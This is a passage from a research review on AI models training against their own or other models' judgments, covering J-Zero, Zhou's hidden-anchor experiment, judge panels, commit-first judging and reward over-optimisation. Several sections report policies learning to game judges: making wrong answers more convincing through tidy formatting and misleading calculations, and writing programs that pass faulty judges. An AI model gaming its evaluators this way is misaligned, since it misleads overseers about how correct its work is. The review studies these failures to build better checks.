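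In the first round, the Solver's answer beat the Challenger's in 87.9% of the pairs, but this later fell to about 66%. The researchers attribute the drop to the tasks becoming so difficult that neither model answered them well, which made the two answers closer in quality.

In the subtask pairs, the combined answer won only 21.1% of the time in the first round, so nearly four in five labels were reversed. It won less than half the time for the first three rounds, then rose to between 70 and 80%. Chu and colleagues say that splitting a task helps only once the Solver can do the parts reliably. The Challenger may also have contributed to the poor start, since it had to divide the task and combine the results without training in either.

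J-Zero used equal numbers of each kind of pair, so only about 54.5% of the Judge's labels were right in the first round, barely better than ordering the pairs at random. The share later rose to about 70%.

The wrong labels seem to have done little harm. In one experiment, the Judge trained only on subtask pairs, and the final Solver still scored 2.1 points higher overall than one trained with a frozen Judge. One possible reason is that the Judge was trained only lightly, for eight steps per round with a batch size of 64. That is about 500 pairs per round if each batch item is one pair.

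This result also makes it less certain that correct labels caused the improvement. In Li and colleagues' captioning experiment, training a policy on randomly ordered pairs helped about as much as training it on verified ones. Chu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a Judge trained on randomly ordered pairs, which would be the most direct test.

### Ten rounds of improvement

The table gives average scores on two groups of benchmarks. The first has 11 tests with checkable answers, in maths, general reasoning and instruction following. The second has three tests with open-ended answers, which other AI models graded.

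| Method | 4B, checkable | 4B, open-ended | 8B, checkable | 8B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.9 | 9.6 | 50.7 | 13.2 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 | 53.1 | 15.3 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 | 55.0 | 15.5 |
| J-Zero, frozen Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 | – | – |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 | 58.6 | 23.4 |

J-Zero raised the two base models' scores by 9.5 and 7.9 points on checkable tasks, and by 11.2 and 10.2 points on open-ended ones. The 4B model's scores on both kinds of task rose in every round up to the tenth, when the training budget ran out. R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two rounds.

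About two-thirds of the 4B model's open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval 2.0, where its score rose from 6.2 to 28.6. On the hard prompts in Arena-Hard, a more difficult test, the score rose only from 2.5 to 4.8.

J-Zero's gains also depended heavily on the starting model. When Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for the Challenger and the Solver, J-Zero raised the overall score by only 1.1 points, compared with 10.3 for Qwen3-4B-Base. The two models differ in family and size, but the Llama model had also learned to follow instructions before J-Zero training began. Perhaps much of Qwen's gain came from learning to answer like an assistant, which the Judge could already reward.

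### What retraining the Judge added

One experiment ran the same loop with a frozen Judge to isolate the effect of retraining. The Solver did about as well as in the full version for three rounds, then levelled off and finished 1.66 points lower on checkable tasks and 4.44 points lower on open-ended ones.

Chu and colleagues conclude that the Solver had reached the frozen Judge's ceiling. The timing is consistent with this, but the final scores don't show why the Solver stopped improving. It might have run out of differences the Judge could detect, or it might have started to exploit the Judge's mistakes. Retraining could help in either case, because a Judge that keeps changing is a harder target. Training a new Solver from scratch against a frozen copy of the final Judge would help distinguish these explanations.

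With a frozen 3B Judge, the Solver scored 19.6 on open-ended tasks, higher than the 16.4 it reached with the frozen 8B Judge. This is the opposite of what a simple ceiling would produce if the larger Judge was better at telling answers apart. Retraining the 3B Judge raised the open-ended score to 22.3 but added only 0.6 points on checkable tasks. The researchers report one score for each setup, so it is hard to know how much of these differences is due to chance.

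The 8B Judge also improved slightly on an outside benchmark, RM-Bench, where its score rose from 92.61 to 93.95 over the ten rounds. Most of the gain came from pairs where the better answer was plainer in style, on which accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 97.4% to 96.7%, on pairs where the better answer was more elaborate. This is good evidence against the worry about padding, since a Judge that had learned to prefer padded answers should have done worse on the pairs with a plainer better answer.

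### How much "zero data" leaves out

The name J-Zero is accurate in the narrow sense that models wrote all the tasks, answers and new preference pairs used in the loop. However, the Judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, so human preferences had already shaped it. Liu and colleagues had trained that model on 26 million preference pairs with the help of human-verified examples, and ten rounds of J-Zero added only about 5,000 more pairs.

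This also makes the comparison with R-Zero and G-Zero uneven, because neither had access to a trained reward model. Even with its Judge frozen, J-Zero beat both in both groups of tests. On checkable tasks, the frozen version's lead over R-Zero was about two-thirds as large as the full version's.

Human input also came through the Challenger's prompt, which listed the kinds of task to write, asked for maths only about one time in six and included two examples. The researchers used benchmark scores to decide when to stop training. For each method, they stopped when the average in either group of benchmarks began to fall, and kept the checkpoint from just before the drop. In the main 4B experiment, J-Zero's scores never fell, so the rule mostly helped the baselines by choosing their best checkpoints. But anyone running the loop for longer would need some trusted test to know when to stop. By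 contrast, Claude's checks of the labels only measured the labels' accuracy and played no part in training.

Chu and colleagues list the Judge's existing checkpoint as a limitation, but they don't discuss how much of the improvement came from it. They attribute the sustained improvement mainly to retraining the Judge. The frozen-Judge experiment supports this for the later rounds, since both versions began with the same Judge and only the version with the retrained Judge kept improving.

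With the frozen Judge, the 4B Solver still achieved about 82% of J-Zero's total gain on checkable tasks and 60% of its gain on open-ended ones, so J-Zero doesn't show that the starting Judge was unimportant. The results with the 3B Judge don't show this either, because that Judge comes from the same Skywork family.

A real test would start with a Judge that had never learned from preference labels. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) describes a similar loop, in which one language model writes the questions, answers them and judges the results. Chu and colleagues suggest building all three roles from one model as future work, but in R-Zero, using one model as both Challenger and Solver made the majority labels less accurate, and performance peaked after a single round. Bad early labels could be another difficulty. In J-Zero, only about 54.5% of the first round's labels were right. Skywork already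 ranked most answers well, so it could tolerate a few hundred bad labels, but a Judge that had to learn its first preferences from them might not improve enough to benefit from the better labels that came later.

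## The hidden-anchor experiment: a model trained against its own judgments

J-Zero started with a judge that had already learned from millions of preference pairs. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested a loop without that advantage. A model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. The problems had known answers, but Zhou used them only to check the verdicts. By the end, the model passed 94% of its answers, and about 20% were correct.

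### Training on the model's own verdicts

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and problems from GSM8K. One round went as follows:

1. The model answers each of 128 training problems four times.
2. The same model reads each answer, without a reference solution, and scores it from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 is a pass.
3. An answer that passed and one that failed on the same problem form a preference pair.
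4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model starts the next round.

Zhou then had the model answer and judge 1,319 separate test problems, and compared its final answers with the answer key. This key, the "hidden anchor", never appears in a prompt or affects a reward, so if the pass rate rises while accuracy doesn't, the judge is overrating the answers.

After two rounds, the pass rate had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%. Of the resulting 73.5-point gap, 50.7 points existed before training because the judge was lenient from the start. In a longer version with five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy still hardly changed.

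Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning mode and requiring it to return only a final answer and a short trace of its working. When allowed to work the problems out, the same model could solve about 93% of them. Suppressing its reasoning left many wrong answers for training to act on, without changing the problems. When Zhou let the policies reason, as a developer normally would, the gap after training was only 8.6 to 12.5 points.

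### How large the gap can get

Let a be the policy's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge passes (the true-positive rate) and f the share of wrong answers that it passes (the false-positive rate). Every pass is either a correct answer or a wrong one, so

pass rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Before training, a was 0.209, t was 0.964 and f was 0.651. The formula gives 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716, which matches the measured pass rate. The judge passed nearly all the correct answers, but about 72% of the answers it passed were wrong (0.515/0.716).

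Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t)

Since f can't be more than 1 and the last term can't increase the gap, the gap is at most 1 − a. This bound also follows from the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 100%. It shows how much room a policy has to mislead its judge. Zhou calculates it from the accuracy before training, which works as long as training doesn't make the policy less accurate.

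| Setting | Starting accuracy (%) | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) | Wrong answers passed after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning off | 20.9 | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6 |
| 8B model, reasoning off | 32.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0 |
| 4B model, reasoning on | 83.6 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0 |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA | 89.3 | 10.7 | −4.1 | – |

The third row shows why a small gap can be misleading. With reasoning on, the judge still passed 54% of the wrong answers, but the model gave few wrong answers. A policy working on problems near the limit of its ability would give many more wrong answers.

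A harder benchmark doesn't always produce a bigger gap. On the two hardest levels of MATH, Qwen3-4B reached 63.7% accuracy with reasoning on, and the gap before training was 8.6 points.

### Why the pass rate rose

The policy and the judge were the same model, so training might have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou used a frozen copy of the original judge to score answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 test problems, the frozen judge passed 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. The judge was fixed, so the wrong answers must have become more convincing. They were also shorter on average, with a tidy structure and incorrect arithmetic.

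Training would have favoured such answers whenever all four attempts at a problem were wrong, because a preference pair could then only rank a wrong answer that passed above a wrong answer that failed. At 21% accuracy, this would happen on about 39% of problems (0.79⁴) if all problems were equally hard. The true share is probably higher, since some problems are harder than others.

In a control experiment, Zhou used the same data and DPO but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The gap stayed about the same and accuracy rose by three points, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. But three points is a small gain for perfect rewards. This short training run couldn't have taught the model much, so it is less surprising that accuracy stayed flat when the model trained on its own verdicts.

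### Other judges and a panel of three

A model might be unusually bad at judging its own answers, so Zhou gave the same answers to other judges. The panel in the last row consisted of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, and it passed an answer only if all three models passed it.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed, before training (%) | Wrong answers passed, after training (%) | t − f, before | t − f, after |
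|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 65.1 | 90.6 | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 | 0.270 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 | 0.377 | 0.165 |
| Panel of three | 43.8 | 55.2 | 0.311 | 0.086 |

The last two columns show how well each judge separated correct answers from wrong ones, where 0 means not at all. After training, Llama rejected more wrong answers than the others did, but it also rejected more correct ones, so it was little better at telling the two apart.

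These figures come from the run most favourable to the panel. Over three runs, the panel passed an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training.

Using the panel's verdict as the reward taught the policy to satisfy all three judges, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share passed by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy stayed the same. Using only Llama as the judge for a Qwen policy also left a gap of about 40 points.

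### Why a panel shares the weakness

Suppose three judges all score how plausible an answer looks. Half the wrong answers are clumsy, and each judge passes 20% of them. The other half are plausible, and each judge passes 90% of them. Each judge therefore passes 55% of all wrong answers. All three would pass the same wrong answer 37% of the time, the average of 0.2³ and 0.9³, compared with 0.55³ ≈ 17% if their mistakes were unrelated. The rate is higher because the judges are lenient about the same answers. If training then made every wrong answer plausible, the rate would rise to 73%.

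Zhou proves a general version of this. If each judge is more likely to pass an answer the more plausible it looks, and the judges share no other influence, the chance that all of them pass a wrong answer is at least the product of their separate rates of doing so. Other voting rules have the same problem as long as an extra vote in favour can never turn a pass into a fail. The proof doesn't cover a judge that uses other evidence, such as the result of running the code.

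If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, the panel would have passed 47% of the wrong answers. It passed 55%, so correlation explains only part of its failure. Most of the rest came from each judge becoming easier to fool, even though the policy had trained only on Qwen's verdicts. On 255 problems, all three judges passed a wrong answer after training but had not all done so before. On 117 of these, none of the three had passed the earlier answer.

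Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found strongly correlated errors in judges that nobody had trained a policy to fool. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The questions were often ambiguous, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. But Kohli also got about two effective votes on pairs from RewardBench.

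### Making the judge commit to an answer

Suppose pencils cost 30 cents each or $1.20 for a pack of five, and a problem asks for the lowest price of exactly 12. A policy might answer $2.88 by multiplying 12 by the pack price of 24 cents per pencil. A judge that sees this calculation may find it reasonable, but one that works out the price first will probably get $3.00 (two packs and two single pencils) and notice that the answers differ.

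Zhou tested two ways of getting the judge to do this:

- **Recomputing.** The prompt tells the judge to solve the problem before giving a score, and to reject the answer if it is uncertain. The judge passed 71.9% of the wrong answers.
- **Committing first.** The judge must write "My answer:" followed by its own answer before making any comparison, and a pass requires the two to match. The judge passed 1.2% of the wrong answers.

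The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases. The 1.2% comes from the subset of 128 problems, where it amounts to about one wrong answer. But a stricter version, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, gave almost the same result on the full test set. The judge passed 1.0–1.2% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones.

An independent judge can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't be higher than its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The recomputing judge's false-positive rate was far above that, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its verdict. The committed judge's rate was well below 7%, because two wrong numbers rarely coincide. On yes–no questions, any two wrong answers match, so the judge would pass a wrong answer whenever it was wrong itself.

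Committing first may not explain the whole improvement. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the solver in Zhou's later experiments had reasoning switched on and could write up to 2,048. Zhou doesn't report a recomputing judge with that allowance, so the effect of committing is hard to separate from the effect of having more tokens for reasoning.

The setup was also unusually favourable. A solver with 93% accuracy checked a policy with 21% accuracy, and both were the same model under different restrictions.

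When the independent solver's verdict was the reward, the judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This reward kept wrong answers from inflating the score, but accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can improve by training on it.

### Gemma and computer code

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no real change in accuracy, and the judge went from passing 54% of wrong answers to passing between 75% and 82%. The other two runs showed no inflation, so this kind of training doesn't always lead to reward hacking. Gemma's answers became longer in the three hacked runs, whereas Qwen's convincing errors had become shorter.

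In three new runs, Qwen3-4B solved the problems independently and supplied the reward, and none showed inflation. But one of the three matching runs with the ordinary judge hadn't shown inflation either, so only two of the comparisons test the remedy. Qwen3-4B also came from a different model family, which makes this a weaker test of self-judgment.

The experiments on code did not suppress reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and judged them, while hidden unit tests provided the true results. Zhou did no training here and only selected the programs the judge rated highest. Choosing from 16 programs instead of taking one raised the gap from 20 points to 58.8 points, but the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

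Committing first helped less with code, because two correct programs can look completely different and the judge can't check for a match. It reduced the gap for an 8B judge from 37.8 points to 22.7. The 1.7B judge got most of its own solutions wrong, and committing first increased its gap from 58.8 points to 63.7.

Stronger models also struggle to recognise their own faulty code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested two of them on faulty programs they had written that had passed an incomplete set of tests. The models rated a correct program above a faulty one about 62% and 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

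### A reply on judges that commit to wrong answers

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, looked at whether people use Zhou's remedy and what happens when the judge can't solve the task. None of 24 default judge configurations in eight popular evaluation frameworks required the judge to commit first. Nine used the recomputing version that had failed in Zhou's experiment. (Gozel is founding a company that assesses evaluators.)

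In the experiment that followed, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short programs in 12 batches of eight, with the two best from each batch guiding the next. Half of a program's score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted a program as gaming the evaluation if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests.

One task was to merge intervals that touch or overlap. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs gamed the ordinary judge. The winning program merged 1–2 with 3–4, although they don't touch. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to commit to its own solution first, no programs gamed it in either run.

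Another task was to parse written durations. The judge's own solution wrongly accepted malformed text, and making the judge commit to it raised the number of gamed programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. By the end of one of these runs, the programs passed 66.7% of the hidden checks, the same share as the judge's solution, but their average score was 0.99.

Gozel suggests asking a judge to solve the task a few times before trusting it. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so the success there may have been partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three, and only four of 96 programs gamed Haiku even when it did not commit first. A more capable model is therefore not always the safer judge. The experiment covered only four small tasks, two of which were too easy to show any effect, so it demonstrates the problem without showing how common it is.

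Lenient judging also appears outside maths and code. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), models with no reference answer judged answers about a type of solar cell. Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0%. Both models' verdicts implied an accuracy more than double the true one.

### Earlier measurements of reward over-optimisation

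Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this kind of divergence well before Zhou, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a large reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked how the large model scored the policies' outputs.

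The score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the original. When a reward model picks the best of n answers, the true gain is

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is R = d(α − β log d). Here α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how quickly the reward model's mistakes cancel the improvement. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of n gives the largest gain at d = 2, or about 150 answers. The gain is back to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem.

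The pattern also appears in methods without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO, the method Zhou used.

The benefit of more preference data grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the policy may move, measured by KL divergence. When log M is smaller than K, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the gain by only about 41%, and letting the policy move further doesn't help. The formula closely matched results from experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It describes a fixed reward model, whereas Chu and colleagues designed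 J-Zero to keep the judge suited to the latest policy.

Zhou's result differs in that accuracy never rose. This may be partly because the policy had little room to improve without reasoning, since even perfect rewards produced only a small improvement. Zhou also measured quality with an answer key, so a persuasive wrong answer couldn't raise the score.

A strong model is a less secure standard. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the source of true scores. Policies trained against judges that didn't reason soon scored worse with gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored very well, but they did so by learning to write answers that deceive model judges in general. One of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash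 with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

### When self-reward works

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) reported in *RLSR* that models could improve by judging their own answers. One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as using 3, 7 and 25 to make 46 (25 + 3 × 7). The other was integration, where a 7B model reached the qualifying standard for a university competition. Overall, self-judgment worked about as well as a formal check.

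These tasks are much easier to check than to solve. Checking a Countdown answer takes only a little arithmetic, and a judge can check an integral by differentiating it. Checking a word problem, by contrast, usually means solving it again, so a judge that skips this step must rely mostly on how the answer looks.

Even on these tasks, policies judged by smaller models quickly learned to get wrong answers accepted by using misleading calculations and formatting. GPT-4o resisted such attempts under various judging prompts. RLSR and Zhou's experiment therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both fit the idea that self-judgment works when the judge can carry out a real check and does so.

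Other successes also depend on specific conditions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model earned rewards for giving consistent answers. At first it did about as well as with correct labels, but then it learned to be consistent instead of correct. Zhou's remedy carries a similar risk, because a judge that commits to an answer without seeing the policy's can still make the same mistakes as the policy. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids much of the danger by having a coding agent judge only between attempts that have already passed all the tests, so a wrong verdict can reward a clumsy way of working but not a program that fails the tests.

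*Grad2Reward* (2026) is harder to fit into this account. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters learned to answer open-ended questions, many of them medical, almost as well from its own verdicts as from those of much larger judges. This shows that a larger judge added little, but not that the small one was reliable, since judges of different sizes can share the same weaknesses.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) offer a more exact way to compare these cases in *Rate or Fate?*, which models GRPO training with a judge that makes mistakes at fixed rates. The outcome depends on J = t − f, the difference shown in the table of judges above. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually become rarer, and a lower positive J only slows this down. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. In experiments on programming tasks with random errors added to the rewards, the trend reversed at J = 0, as predicted.

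By this rule, Zhou's policy should have improved, since J started at 0.313. When errors are random, every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, so a policy can't gain by favoring some wrong answers over others. But a real judge passes some wrong answers much more often than others, so training can raise f by moving the policy toward those answers without making it more accurate. This happened in Zhou's experiment, where J fell to 0.059. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may drift during training, in which case J gives only the current direction. A good J at the start therefore doesn't guarantee that training will keep working, and measuring J again later requires problems with known answers.

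## Measured and proved limits of self-judgment

Zhou's model gained no accuracy from training on its own verdicts, while J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds with a judge that had already learned from human preferences. These results leave open how far a model can improve using its own judgments and how many trusted labels are needed to tell whether an evaluator is reliable. Researchers have studied both questions with formal models and controlled experiments.

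### The generation–verification gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured what a model could gain from judging its own answers, before any training on the verdicts. For a generator f and a verifier g, they define the gap as

gap(f, g) = Q(f[w]) − Q(f)

Q(f) is the average quality of f's answers, such as the share that are correct. f[w] is f with each answer's probability multiplied by a weight w that depends on g's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the simplest case, w is 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest, so f[w] keeps only the answers that pass.

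Suppose a model attempts a problem 100 times and gets it right 40 times. When it verifies its own answers, it passes 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. That leaves 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 40% to 67%, a gap of 27 points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides this gain by the room for improvement (here 27/60, or about 0.44). They do so because a model that is already right 99% of the time can't gain more than one point.

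For pass-or-fail verdicts on one problem, the definition works out to

gap = a(1 − a)(t − f) / pass rate

where a is the accuracy, t is the share of right answers that pass and f is now the share of wrong answers that pass. The gap is positive only if right answers pass more often than wrong ones.

The generation–verification gap differs from the gap between pass rate and accuracy in Zhou's experiment. Putting Zhou's overall figures into the formula gives a value of about 7 points before training and 1 point after, so filtering the trained model's answers by its own verdicts would hardly have raised accuracy.

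### Which models and tasks have a gap

Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers per question. On school and competition maths, the smallest models showed no gap under almost every method of asking for a verdict. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. A stronger verifier widened the gap, while a stronger generator narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to detect.

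A task can be easy to check in principle but too hard for a particular model to check. Checking a 4-by-4 Sudoku solution only requires looking for repeated digits, but among the Qwen2 models only the 72B version had a substantial gap. Filtering would have raised the share of puzzles it solved from 8.8% to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of maths checking in pretraining but little Sudoku checking.

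On trivia questions, the gap was below one point at every model size, even though the 72B model answered 41% of them correctly. The researchers argue that a model has either learned a fact or not, so checking its answers adds little.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to eight models from four families. The models learned to tell the true version of a fact from a false one before they could supply the answer. With enough repetition, the two abilities usually converged. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the answer much faster than the ability to recognise it.

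The two results may be compatible. Davidson and colleagues mostly asked models about answers that someone else had supplied, while Song and colleagues had models filter their own. A model already judges its own wrong answers plausible, so they are probably harder for it to reject.

Recognition can also fail when facts change. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models switched to the new answer but still accepted the old one. A judge in this state would pass outdated answers.

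### Why progress slows

When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Single attempts became more accurate, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell, perhaps because the models failed to recognise rare correct answers.

Some of the apparent progress came from formatting rather than judging. In the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than the gap because they learned to put their answers in the format the scoring program expected.

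Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe the slowdown mathematically in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. Let U_s be the model's average uncertainty about an ordinary answer, and U_v its uncertainty about the answer it selects after scoring several attempts. Lower is better for both, and the gap is G = U_s − U_v. The model then changes according to

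dU_s/dt = −αE, dU_v/dt = −βE, where E ≈ kG − b

Like potential energy, E drives change until it runs out. The ordinary answers improve faster than the selected ones (α > β), so the gap narrows, E falls, and improvement in both slows exponentially.

For example, suppose U_s starts at 1.0 and U_v at 0.6, ordinary answers improve twice as fast as selected ones, half the gap closes in each round, and b is 0. U_s then falls from 1.0 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, approaching a limit of 0.2. If the selected answers didn't improve at all, U_s would stop at 0.6. The final result therefore depends on the size of the initial gap and on how much the verifier improves. J-Zero retrains its Judge for a similar reason, to raise the limit that a fixed judge puts on improvement.

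Exponential curves fitted the data from ten epochs of training the small model Phi-4-mini, with an R² above 0.9. This is only weak evidence for the mechanism, because an exponential with adjustable parameters will fit most curves that level off. Sun and colleagues call their mathematical model phenomenological, meaning they chose equations to match the observed behaviour rather than deriving them from how neural networks learn. Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of ability, since a model can become more certain of a wrong answer.

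Adding answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, raised accuracy on MATH by about one more point for Phi-4-mini and three for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, where the small models were already close to DeepSeek-V3's level, they changed accuracy by less than a point. The timing of the outside answers, whether early, late or spread evenly throughout training, made little difference.

### Self-judgment compared with correct labels

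The most direct way to measure how much performance is lost to self-judgment is to run the same training with correct labels. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google, did this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but her statement would be false. So Bob is a knave, and Ann, who told the truth, is a knight.

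The researchers trained Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight. Each model wrote several solutions and judged each one several times. The researchers then paired a solution the model accepted with one it rejected and used these preference pairs for DPO. In a second method, the model revised solutions it had rejected, and the researchers paired a rejected solution with a revision the model accepted. For comparison, they also used the correct answers to build pairs, a method they call oracle supervision.

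| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The third column shows the best of four thresholds for passing a solution, and choosing the best one requires known answers. Qi and colleagues point out that the 12B model with revision reached 98.5% of the accuracy it got with correct labels. That figure includes what the model could already do, so comparing only the improvements is fairer. Revision gave 87% of the improvement that correct labels gave at 12B, 72% at 4B and none at 1B.

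More rounds of training helped the 4B model only a little. Three rounds on its own verdicts raised its accuracy to 44.1%, and moving from easy puzzles to harder ones raised it to 44.8%. With correct labels at both difficulty levels, the model reached 53.3%.

It also reached 53.3% when it used its own verdicts on the easy puzzles and correct labels only on the harder ones. In the opposite order, it reached no more than 48.0%. So correct labels were unnecessary in the first stage but valuable in the second. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that timing matters little, but their outside data were a stronger model's answers, which could be wrong.

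Gains were smaller on ordinary maths. After training on 20,000 prompts from a general reasoning dataset, the 4B model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on a set of 500 MATH problems and didn't improve on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model's verdicts were less reliable on open-ended problems, but they couldn't confirm this because many training prompts had no answer they could check automatically.

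### Learning to verify

If poor checking limits self-improvement, training a model to check its own work might also help it solve problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, rewarding one version for solving maths problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right.

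| Model | Solving accuracy, trained to solve | Solving accuracy, trained to verify | Judging accuracy, before training | Judging accuracy, trained to solve | Judging accuracy, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to verify solutions were about as accurate at solving problems, averaged over six benchmarks, as models trained to solve them. They also used fewer tokens, about a quarter as many at 7B. Judging was tested on another model's solutions, and learning to solve problems left the two smaller models' judging almost unchanged or made it worse. At 7B, though, learning to solve helped judging nearly as much as learning to verify did, so the asymmetry may not hold for larger models.

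The experiment shows that known answers can be about as useful for teaching a model to check solutions as for teaching it to write them. It doesn't show that a model can learn to verify from its own verdicts, because the labels for both kinds of training came from reference answers.

### Does self-training add information?

A common objection to self-training is that it can't add information. A model produces its answers and verdicts from its existing weights, so training on them can't reveal anything about the world that the weights and prompts don't already contain. Song and colleagues give this as a reason not to expect improvement to continue indefinitely.

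The usual reply is that a model can contain information without being able to use it reliably. The rules of Sudoku determine the solution to a puzzle, but a person who knows the rules still has to work it out. Similarly, a model that solves a problem in three attempts out of ten and recognises the right solution can learn to solve it almost every time without acquiring any new facts.

Qi and colleagues' results fit this reply. Self-training made single attempts more accurate but hardly changed the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right. It mostly made the models more consistent at finding solutions they could already reach.

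How much the objection matters therefore depends on the task. A model can't learn last night's lottery numbers by judging its own answers. For a puzzle, computation can replace new data if the model can soundly check its answers. When it can't, as in Zhou's experiment, training makes its mistakes more convincing.

### How many labels a check takes

To find out whether an evaluator is reliable, someone can draw answers at random, label them and count how often the evaluator agrees. If it agrees with a share p of n labels, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% agreement and a margin of 2 points, this gives

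n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02² ≈ 1,540

A margin of 5 points takes about 250 labels, and a margin of 1 point takes over 6,000.

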